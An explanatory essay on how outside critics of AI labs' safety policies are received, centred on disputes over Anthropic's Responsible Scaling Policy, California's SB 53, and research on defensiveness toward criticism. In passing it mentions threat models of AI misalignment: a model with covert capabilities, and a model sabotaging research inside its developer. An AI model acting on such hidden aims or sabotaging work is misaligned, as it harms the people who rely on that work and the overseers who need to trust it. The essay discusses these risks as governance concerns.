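# How factual errors in outside safety critiques affect their uptake inside AI labs

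## What is an outside safety critique, and how does a lab come to act on one?

An outside safety critique is published criticism of how an AI company handles the dangers of its own models, written by someone the company does not employ. These companies, known in the field as labs, build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the best known. Their critics are journalists, watchdog groups, independent researchers, auditors and people who post on internet forums. Some critiques contain mistakes, which can give a lab a good reason, or just an excuse, to discount them. No known study directly measures how factual errors affect a critique's reception inside an AI lab. The evidence is mostly case histories, along with experiments from other settings.

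### Who the critics are and what they can see

Critiques vary widely in form. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a formal-sounding accusation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and OpenAI's denial. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a measurement by an outside group, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by an independent commentator, praises the company but also lists many disappointments.

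Most of these people work from public material. They read the documents labs publish and can try any model a lab has released. They learn a little more from leaks, and part of Mowshowitz's post concerns a draft AI bill that leaked from Anthropic. Former staff can describe things that aren't in any document, if their contracts allow it. SB 53, a California law, forbids labs to retaliate against certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company, but it does not list journalists among those recipients.

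Much of what AI labs do is hidden from outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, with little information on subjects such as safety practices and pre-release testing. Critics therefore often have to infer what a lab did from what it published, and some of those inferences are wrong.

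### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level pairs capabilities with precautions. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, well enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them. It would also have to have experts attack the model in tests before release. If capabilities advanced faster than precautions,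 the company would pause. Anthropic also committed to defining the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, a commitment that was later disputed.

The current policy is harder to read as a set of promises. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". Anyone who wants to show that Anthropic broke its word must first establish whether the passage they are quoting is a plan, a recommendation or a goal, and which version it comes from. There have been nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

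A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing its safety tests and their results. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which give its overall assessment of the danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An outsider can contest any one of these claims, but has only the public version of the report, while Anthropic's policy is to give the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. An insider who thinks a critic has a fact wrong may therefore be relying on a passage the critic never saw.

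A critic can compare a lab's framework with its system card to check whether the lab kept its commitments. For several years, hardly anyone else did this. Labs had adopted their frameworks voluntarily, so a lab that broke its own rule risked little beyond embarrassment if someone noticed.

That changed in part in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The act, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish any material change to it within 30 days, with a justification. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved, which they may do in the system card. The act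 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois have since enacted.

Outside readers still matter under this arrangement, because the law mostly holds a lab to whatever the lab chose to write. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that developers write the disclosures themselves and that no substantive standard exists for a model to meet before release. SB 53 doesn't require independent audits either. An earlier version of the bill would have required them from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.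 Only the Attorney General can sue, so a watchdog that finds a mismatch between a framework and a system card can publish it and hope that the Attorney General pursues it.

### The parts of a critique

Suppose a blogger publishes the following about an invented company:

> On March 3, Halden AI released its model Tern. Halden's safety framework requires outside experts to test every model before release, but Tern's system card mentions no such test. Halden skipped it to get ahead of a competitor. A company ought to follow the safety rules it publishes, or change them openly beforehand. Halden has broken its word, and nobody should rely on its framework.

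The first three sentences are factual claims about what a lab said, did or built, which evidence could show to be true or false. The fourth contains two inferences, which are conclusions the critic draws from the facts. The first is easy to miss. The blogger knows that the card mentions no test and concludes that none took place. The second concerns Halden's motive. "A company ought to follow the safety rules it publishes" is a standard, or normative claim, about what the lab ought to do. The last sentence is the verdict, which depends on all the other claims except perhaps the one about motive.

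Critics often don't state the standard they are judging a lab by. For example, the finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace while its chief executive urges a slowdown is a criticism only if a company should do what its chief executive says the industry should do. Many readers will assume this without noticing, and others will reject it.

The damage an error does depends on how much the critique's conclusion relies on the mistaken claim. If Halden actually released Tern on March 5, the blogger made a peripheral error, and correcting the date leaves the conclusion intact. If the framework requires outside tests only for models above a certain capability, and Tern falls below it, then a central claim is false and the conclusion fails. The claim about motive falls between these two. Even if Halden proved that competition played no part in its decision, it would still have broken its rule,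 though readers might judge the breach less harshly.

### Kinds of factual error

The sentences in the middle column below are invented. The documents they get wrong are real.

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Anthropic gives its staff no way to report breaches of its safety policy." | Anthropic has a reporting process, and staff can use it anonymously. |
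| Outdated text | "Anthropic's policy commits it to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind." | The 2023 version did. The current one ties the promise of delay to particular scenarios, such as a clear lead over competitors. |
| Misread policy | "Anthropic must submit every Risk Report to outside review." | The automatic duty covers only reports that deal with highly capable models and also have significant redactions. |
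| Wrong number or unit | "SB 53 allows fines of $1 billion per violation." | The maximum is $1 million. A billion dollars is the property damage that counts as catastrophic in the act. |
| A promise never made | "Anthropic promised to meet its industry-wide recommendations whatever its rivals do." | Anthropic expressly declined to promise this. |
| Inference stated as fact | "Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 so that it could release its next model." | The rewrite is a fact and the motive is a guess. Anthropic's stated reason is that a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace. |

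These kinds of error can overlap. A critic who misses a condition in a rule has misread a policy, but the lab may well say the critic attributed to it a promise it never made. Sometimes it is also unclear whether the critic made an error. According to Nolan, OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the Preparedness Framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

Labs can make some of these mistakes more likely. When one policy goes through five versions in a year, a critic who quotes the spring text in the autumn may be careless, but the mistake is easy to make. The law creates another chance for error. Anthropic notes in the RSP that it addresses SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the RSP is not automatically a breach of the framework that the state can enforce.

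### Routes into a lab

SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for the public to contact them. Critiques also arrive by less official routes, and what can happen to one next depends largely on who reads it first.

A journalist's request for comment goes to the lab's press office. A draft may go there too, if the critic offers pre-publication review, which lets the lab point out errors before the piece is published. A spokesperson can respond and ask for corrections, but does not decide which safeguards a model gets. In the OpenAI case, the visible changes that day were to the news story. Fortune changed its headline and moved the company's denial higher up.

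Safety staff are more likely to come across a critique on a forum such as LessWrong, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. They can often tell quickly whether a technical claim is right. They usually can't change a policy themselves, but they can raise a concern through formal channels. Anthropic staff can report suspected noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The company commits to investigating promptly and updating the board on such reports every quarter. SB 53 requires large developers to give safety employees an anonymous reporting channel, send the person who reported monthly progress updates, and disclose reports to officers and directors every quarter. A forum post could reach the board this way if an employee finds it credible enough to file a report based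 on it.

The policy team deals with legislators and regulators, so it will care most about a critique that alleges a breach of law or that lawmakers might take up. It can prepare a clarification or draft new wording, but it doesn't decide whether the wording is adopted. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

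Leaders sometimes respond to critics personally. Mowshowitz discusses a reply by Amodei to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's public defense of Anthropic's record, including his statement that the company held back its Mythos model for four months. Persuading the chief executive matters a lot because Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what that means for deployment. They need explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose the risk anyway.

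Directors and trustees have the most authority over the policy, and the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. They are also probably the furthest from the critics. They will learn much of what they know about a critique from briefings by staff or executives, some of whom may have done the work being criticized.

### Degrees of uptake

Uptake means what a lab does with a critique. It has five degrees:

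0. Unnoticed. Nobody in a position to use the critique reads it.
1. Noticed. People inside read it and perhaps argue about it, but nothing appears in public.
2. Answered. The lab replies publicly, to concede, explain or dispute.
3. Corrected. The lab amends a document, for example by adding a missing test result or rewording an unclear rule. Its practice stays the same.
4. Changed. The lab alters a policy or a decision: it adds a safeguard, say, or delays a release.

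The scale measures how far a critique progressed, not how well the lab responded. A lab can answer with a deflection, which disputes a detail without addressing the central claim, or make a change that the critic opposes. If Halden responded to the complaint about Tern by deleting the rule on outside tests, that would still count as "changed", and SB 53 would only require Halden to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

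Two of the degrees are also hard to observe. Outsiders can't tell a critique that staff debated for a week from one that nobody opened, so the public record probably understates how often labs notice their critics. At the top of the scale, the record may overstate critics' influence, because a change that follows a critique may have had other causes. Anthropic revised its RSP in February, April (twice), May and July 2026, so almost any criticism of the policy from early that year came shortly before a revision. Timing alone is weak evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger when the lab credits the critic, insiders describe the decision, or the new text fixes the exact fault the critic pointed out.

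## What happened when a critique of Anthropic got one fact wrong?

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, for the first time, activated the ASL-3 protections it had designed for more dangerous models. The same day, a journalist accused the company of dropping an older promise. His article misstated Anthropic's current policy, and a forum writer who repeated the error soon apologized. Every version of the policy is public, so anyone can check who was right, and the answer is less clear-cut than the apology suggests.

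### What Anthropic promised in 2023

"ASL" had two meanings in the first RSP. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the term referred mainly to a set of safety measures, but that people could also call a model "ASL-3" if its capabilities were dangerous enough to need those measures. The company placed its then-current models at ASL-2 and defined ASL-3 as the next level. It thought ASL-4 was too far off to define, so it promised to stay one level ahead and "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

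The more detailed wording of the promise committed Anthropic to producing two things before it first trained an ASL-3 model: a description of the capabilities that make a model ASL-4, and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests designed to trigger before a model has those capabilities. Anthropic planned to run its tests each time a model's effective compute (the scale of its training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that no model could go from harmless to dangerous between tests. For one of the ASL-3 dangers, autonomous replication, the 2023 policy already contained such a test, with a list of tasks and a pass mark of 50%. Anthropic was still developing the tests for help with weapons.

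The detailed wording covered capabilities and tests. It did not mention ASL-4 safeguards, which turned out to matter.

### The exchange

Freelance journalist Garrison Lovely made the accusation in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in his newsletter, Obsolete. He quoted the 2023 promise and wrote that the latest RSP, from May 14, "doesn't publicly define ASL-4", even though Anthropic was treating its new model as ASL-3. He had asked Anthropic about this, and a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked.

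Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI safety, posted a shorter and harsher version on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4, and had changed its policy to escape the promise while telling almost nobody. He concluded that nobody could trust Anthropic's commitments when they conflicted with its commercial interests, and that people should not work there on AI capabilities.

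Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and posts in a personal capacity, replied, "This is false." He wrote that the ASL-4 thresholds were "clearly specified" in the current policy as CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and AI R&D-4 (research that improves AI itself). Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both before release, found that it reached neither, and described the tests in the system card.

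Samin retracted his post and apologized. He said he had only glanced at the policy's table of contents, had seen no ASL-4 there, and had trusted Obsolete for the rest. Later he remembered the copy on the second forum and apologized there too.

Lovely joined the discussion, agreed that the policy specified thresholds, and quoted the more exact wording from 2023, but he did not retract his critique. Anthropic had meanwhile contacted him to make the same point. The updated Obsolete article reports Anthropic's response and claims more narrowly that the current policy has high-level capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacks the detailed warning sign evaluations that Anthropic had also promised.

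Anthropic could have prevented some of this. Lovely asked the company his question before he published, and he reports that it replied then that the 2023 policy was out of date. The thresholds were the best answer to his sentence about ASL-4, but they came up only afterwards.

### Checking the claims

| Claim | Who made it | What the policy texts show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. | Lovely, Samin | True. |
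| The May 2025 policy does not define ASL-4. | Lovely, Samin | Wrong about dangerous capabilities, largely right about safeguards. |
| The ASL-4 thresholds are CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. | Hubinger | Right about CBRN-4. AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security. |
| The October 2024 revision explains the change. | Anthropic's spokesperson | Partly. Anthropic then stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, but it recorded dropping the ASL-4 promise in March 2025. |
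| Anthropic's web page on the policy's history does not mention the dropped promise. | Samin, Lovely | True. |
| Anthropic told almost nobody. | Samin | Overstated. The changelog inside the policy records the decision and a reason. |
| The May 2025 policy lacks the promised warning sign evaluations. | Lovely, after the update | True. |

The sentence that caused the trouble was true in one sense and false in another. In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed "ASL" to mean safeguards only and began describing dangerous capabilities separately, as Capability Thresholds. Lovely had a point under the newer definition. The glossary of the May 2025 policy has entries for the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards but none for ASL-4, and Anthropic wrote that it would explain the ASL-4 safeguards "in a future update". Its only hint was that ASL-4 security would protect a model's weights from theft by states. In *Anthropic's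 RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund observed in 2026 that Anthropic never clearly defined these standards.

But the detailed promise of 2023 covered capabilities and tests, and Anthropic had fulfilled the part about capabilities. Its description of CBRN-4 is reasonably concrete. A model reaches the threshold if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Lovely's original sentence, which compared the 2023 promise with a policy that used newer terms, would have led readers to think that no such description existed.

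His main accusation still holds. On March 31, 2025, 52 days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations". It argued that capability thresholds don't group neatly into levels, so the old scheme would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A reader could accept that reasoning and still think a company should say so prominently when it withdraws a promise shortly before it falls due. Anthropic called the March changes "minor updates" on the web page that summarizes its revisions, and mentioned the new commitment there but not the one it replaced. "Quietly" is therefore a fair description of the web page, but not of the policy document.

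Hubinger's reply settled whether the thresholds existed and whether Anthropic had tested the model against them. It didn't address the withdrawal of the promise, or whether Anthropic had worked out the tests before it trained Opus 4. The system card can't settle the timing, because it came out with the finished model. Anthropic may well have had suitable tests ready earlier, but the policy doesn't contain them.

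Lovely had also asked what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, citing the rule that the board must approve changes. That answer covers who can release Anthropic from a promise, but not whether doing so was justified in this case. Lovely got no reply before publication to another question, about Anthropic's directors. TIME had reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Lovely noticed that Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

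A reader of the Obsolete article on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a different defense, that perhaps Anthropic had never technically reached ASL-3 because it adopted the ASL-3 measures as a precaution, without deciding that Opus 4 definitely needed them. The 2023 wording gives this little support, because it set the deadline at the moment the ASL-3 tests triggered, and those tests were supposed to trigger early. Anthropic's better defense is that the 2023 wording no longer applied, but that raises the issue of the withdrawal again.

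The mistake did the most damage in Samin's retraction. He recalled that the original commitment had been about thresholds and not safeguards. He was right that it didn't cover safeguards, but he left out that it also covered evaluations, so he conceded more than he had to. He also withdrew his post's accurate observation about the web page, along with everything else. Anyone who stopped reading at the apology would have concluded that the whole accusation was wrong.

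The critique's remaining claim, about whether Anthropic had written down tests and pass marks beforehand, still mattered. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Tests and pass marks set in advance would have left less to judgment. But fixed tests can also miss new risks, set the bar too low, and go out of date, which were the reasons Anthropic gave in October 2024 for dropping them.

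### The confusing labels

Several readers noticed a slip in Hubinger's correction. In the policy's table, the AI R&D-4 threshold requires ASL-3 security, despite its number, and AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4 security.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | Apply ASL-4 deployment and security standards (expected) |
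| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Apply the ASL-3 security standard and make a written case that it has dealt with misalignment risks |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress, packing about two years of it into one | Apply at least ASL-4 security, and probably make a written case |

One reader who compared the wording before and after the March update wondered whether the "4" in AI R&D-4 was a mistake. Another tried to reconstruct the number's history. In October 2024, a single threshold for AI research covered both the automated junior researcher and the dramatic speed-up. In March 2025, Anthropic split it in two and numbered the halves 4 and 5. This reader guessed that the company had moved the researcher threshold up a number because that capability still seemed some way off, and had left the required security unchanged.

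Anthropic's side agreed that the terminology was confusing but denied that the company had dropped ASL-4, and said that both CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 would bring further protections. A critic replied that, with ASL-3 already in place, AI R&D-4 would add only the written case about misalignment and no new protection against misuse. Lovely said he had meant only that Anthropic's policy had changed since 2023, not that the company had abandoned ASL-4.

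If a senior safety researcher at the company could misstate which threshold belonged to which level, Lovely's mistake is weak evidence that he was careless. Anthropic had said in a footnote to the policy that it would aim to clarify unintentional ambiguities in the next update. That update came nine months later and removed both labels.

### A criticism from the same week that was easier to check

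The day after the release, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a different complaint. He wrote that nine days earlier, Anthropic had weakened ASL-3's security requirements, and had then announced that it was activating ASL-3.

The change is in a footnote about employees who might steal a model's weights. Until May 14 the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. The new version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Greenblatt pointed out that the policy does not specify which systems these are. He guessed that the exemption might cover a large share of the technical staff. If so, he doubted that Anthropic could be well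 protected against organized criminals, since hacking an employee and using their access is a standard method.

Greenblatt's starting point was hard to dispute because Anthropic had published a redline, a copy of the policy with the changes marked, and had described the amendment in the changelog. Readers could compare the old and new sentences and check the dates without having to decide what "define" meant or translate between two vocabularies.

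Greenblatt also separated his suspicions from his facts. Under the policy, ASL-3 security has to be in place as soon as Anthropic can't rule out that a model needs it. He worried that the company had reached that point with Opus 4 while its security fell short of the old standard, and had then lowered the standard. But he labeled this a concern and listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. A late security review might have found a weakness, which the company covered with stopgaps until it changed the policy's text. Or the company might not have decided until after May 14 that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, which would have left it about a week before release. His central claim would have stood even if any of these explanations had proved true.

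Anthropic had given its reasons in the changelog before Greenblatt wrote. It argued that the ASL-3 danger for weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, which gets around the safeguards on the public version, than through theft. The few employees able to steal a model hardly change the risk, Anthropic argued. For AI research, it said the main worry at that level is a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not depend on anyone stealing it.

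Greenblatt rejected both arguments. A thief might take a valuable model for some unrelated purpose, after which it could spread. A model able to do a junior researcher's work could speed up a less careful developer that got hold of it. And ASL-3 security has to hold until a model reaches the next threshold, by which time its weights would be worth far more to an attacker. This is a disagreement about risk, which no document can settle. Anthropic could have disclosed how many employees the exemption covers and why the change came eight days before the release, but the changelog and the web page include neither.

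One commenter defended the timing, arguing that when nobody understands the risks well in advance, a company may learn more closer to the time and reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but thought outsiders should treat a late weakening as somewhat bad by default, because the public needs time to object before a policy takes effect. The commenter came to favor a short public comment period before each change.

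A later account from inside the company bears on Greenblatt's worry. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, wrote in February 2026 that people had been confused about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some thought it was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met. His account helps explain why the company wanted the footnote changed, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke the earlier rule, since people disagreed about what the rule was.

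Lovely called Greenblatt's discovery "a more significant walkback than what I originally reported" in the comments on the LessWrong copy of his Obsolete article.

### Version 3 and the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It moved its notes on ASLs to an appendix and dropped the references to ASL-4 standards, so it never had to finish defining them. More importantly, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep its models' risks acceptably low.

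That promise had always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, the exception was much wider. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. This exception appeared in a footnote, and many people still took the policy to be binding.

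Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself and would pause alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was partly responsible for that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, often when he asked about another disputed promise, not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He thought the new version broke a promise in a meaningful sense. Williams and Freund also faulted Anthropic for not correcting the impression, but the change troubled them less. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and thought it better to admit this than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow.

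The timing suggests that the critics didn't prompt the rewrite, although in 2025 they had argued that Anthropic's commitments were weaker than they looked, and in 2026 a leading figure at the company more or less agreed. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, three months before Lovely and Greenblatt published anything about Opus 4. The reasons he gives come mostly from inside the company. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed attackers by then without halting or nearly halting development, possibly for years. Everyone knew the consequences of declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted the pressure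 gone.

The rewrite also went in a direction that few of the critics wanted. Lovely and Greenblatt had objected to Anthropic loosening its commitments, and Anthropic responded to its own difficulties by making fewer of them. Critics may have unintentionally contributed to that. Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated the policy as a sacred cow and regarded any loosening as dishonorable, and he wrote that he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version had he foreseen this. A company that expects readers to hold it to every sentence has a reason to commit to less. That critics contributed is an inference from his remarks, though, and he named design flaws as the main reason for the change.

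The evidence of outside influence is better for a smaller revision. In April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.1, explaining that "readers noted" two places where the wording of version 3 could be clearer. The first described a threshold as AI doubling the rate of progress, which some people could have read as doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities. In the second, it stated outright that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even where the policy didn't require it. Anthropic said that neither edit significantly changed the substance of the policy.

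## Why do people inside labs discount a critic who makes errors?

Samin's mistake about ASL-4 gave anyone at Anthropic a reason to read his next post with more suspicion. Some insiders may treat an error like his as evidence of how carefully a critic works. Others may resent criticism from outside and welcome an excuse to ignore it. Still others may not argue with someone who has the facts wrong because they are short of time and have to protect confidential information. One employee can react in all three ways. Critics can address the first reaction by working more carefully and the third by writing shorter essays, but they can do less about the second because they can't easily stop being outsiders.

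### A mistake as evidence about the critic

Suppose an insider thinks there is a 70% chance that a critic is careful. Careful critics make a visible error in 10% of their critiques and careless ones in 50%. (All these numbers are invented.) The insider then spots an error. Out of 100 such critics, 70 are careful, and 7 of those would have made one. The other 30 are careless, and 15 of them would have. So 7 of the 22 critics with an error are careful:

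P(careful | error) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

An error should lower the insider's confidence in claims they can't check, such as what an unnamed former employee told the critic. If the insider initially saw a 70% chance that the critic was careful, and such claims are true 90% of the time from careful critics and 50% from careless ones, the chance that a given claim is true was 78% before the error (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). Afterwards it is about 63%.

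That is a real loss, but the claim is still more likely true than false. With these numbers, its probability can't fall below 50% however many errors the critic makes, because even careless critics are right half the time. To conclude from the critic's past errors that the claim is false, an insider must make the much stronger assumption that careless critics are usually wrong.

A critic's other errors should not make a claim less credible if an insider can check it against a quoted document, as with Greenblatt's complaint about the security footnote. The main exception is when a critic quotes a sentence accurately but leaves out the next one, which changes its meaning, so a cautious reader also checks the surrounding text.

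The size of the discount depends on how often careful people make the same mistake. Even Hubinger got the ASL-4 labels wrong. If 30% of careful critics would make that mistake, rather than 10%, a critic who makes it still has a 58% chance of being careful. Samin's admission that he hadn't read the policy properly is stronger evidence against his reliability than the error itself, because working that way will produce other errors.

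A single error is weaker evidence of carelessness in a long critique than in a short one, provided the reader checks every claim. Suppose careful critics get one claim in 100 wrong and careless critics get seven wrong. In a post with ten claims, about 10% of careful critics and 50% of careless ones will make at least one error. In an essay with fifty claims, a careless critic would typically make three or four errors, so an insider who checks them all and finds only one should become more confident that the critic is careful. An insider who stops at the first error misses that evidence.

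| What the insider has found | Chance the critic is careful | Chance that an uncheckable claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% | 78% |
| One error | 32% | 63% |
| Errors in two separate critiques | 9% | 53% |
| One error of a kind that 30% of careful critics make | 58% | 73% |
| One error after checking fifty claims | 88% | 85% |

### Defensiveness toward outsiders

People also discount outside criticism that contains no errors. In Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson's *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (2002), Australians read scripts in which a speaker praised or criticized Australia. Some believed the speaker was Australian, and others believed the speaker was from abroad. They tolerated criticism from fellow Australians surprisingly well but became defensive when it came from foreigners. The researchers called this the intergroup sensitivity effect and found it again when the group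 being criticized was university students. In a further experiment, they traced it to a belief that insiders' criticism is more legitimate and constructive.

Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, ran three experiments to test whether people discount foreigners' criticism of Australia for a sensible reason, that foreigners know less about the country. Foreigners with long experience of Australia fared no better than those with none, meeting "just as much defensiveness", as Hornsey said in the University of Queensland's *Its ok if we say it no one else can* (2004). The difference in how participants received Australian and foreign critics was explained by whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive. Australian critics could lose some of their advantage if they had little experience of the country.

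Thürmer and McCrea (2021) write in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* that most of the early studies were too small to be reliable and used ratings that cost participants nothing. Their own larger, preregistered experiment found the effect in both ratings and behavior. In a conference summary, they also report five experiments, with 787 people in total, in which participants paid more to punish critics from outside the group. Two larger studies, of 1,459 and 828 people, confirmed the effect.

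The widest test so far covered 2,207 people in China, Canada and Japan. Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, showed each participant four comments of just over 60 words, each describing people of one nationality as difficult to work with. The researchers randomly attributed each comment to a compatriot of the people it criticized or to a foreigner, so the wording couldn't explain any difference. Participants then awarded the commenter up to 12 lottery tickets. They received half as many themselves, plus a fixed five, so giving fewer tickets also meant getting fewer. When a comment criticized their own country, participants found it less constructive (d = 0.32) and more threatening (d = 0.19) if it came from a foreigner, and gave the foreigner fewer tickets (d = 0.20). These gaps are in standard deviations,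 and by convention 0.2 is small.

Canadian and Japanese participants reacted at least as strongly when a foreigner criticized somebody else's country, so they probably weren't just protecting their own group. Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, found something similar among 808 ethnic Dutch adults. Participants read about a man with either a Dutch or a Middle Eastern name, whose window poster blamed either the Dutch or refugees for problems with the reception of refugees. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 3.48 when he blamed what looked like his own group and 2.94 when he blamed the other one. The lower agreement extended to a Dutchman who blamed refugees, which loyalty to the Dutch doesn't easily explain. Participants seem to have followed a general rule that people should criticize their own side. A lab employee who bristles at an outsider's criticism may be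 following the same rule, as may many readers who have no stake in the company.

### Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

Readers can also resist a critique because of its content, whoever wrote it. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on this, and Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its procedure in detail. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other. Opponents rated the other study 1.8 points better conducted. Both studies had flaws, and the students gave more weight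 to the flaws in the one they disliked.

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer scrutinizing arguments against their existing beliefs and tried harder to refute them. Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop examining evidence. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that a strip of paper would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. Participants who believed that green meant they were healthy stared at it much longer than those who believed that green meant they were ill. In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with mostly damning information, and they stopped turning over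 cards sooner if they disliked him.

An employee who hopes a critique is wrong could search only until they find an error. The error would then be an excuse for discounting the critique, even if the employee sincerely believed it was the reason.

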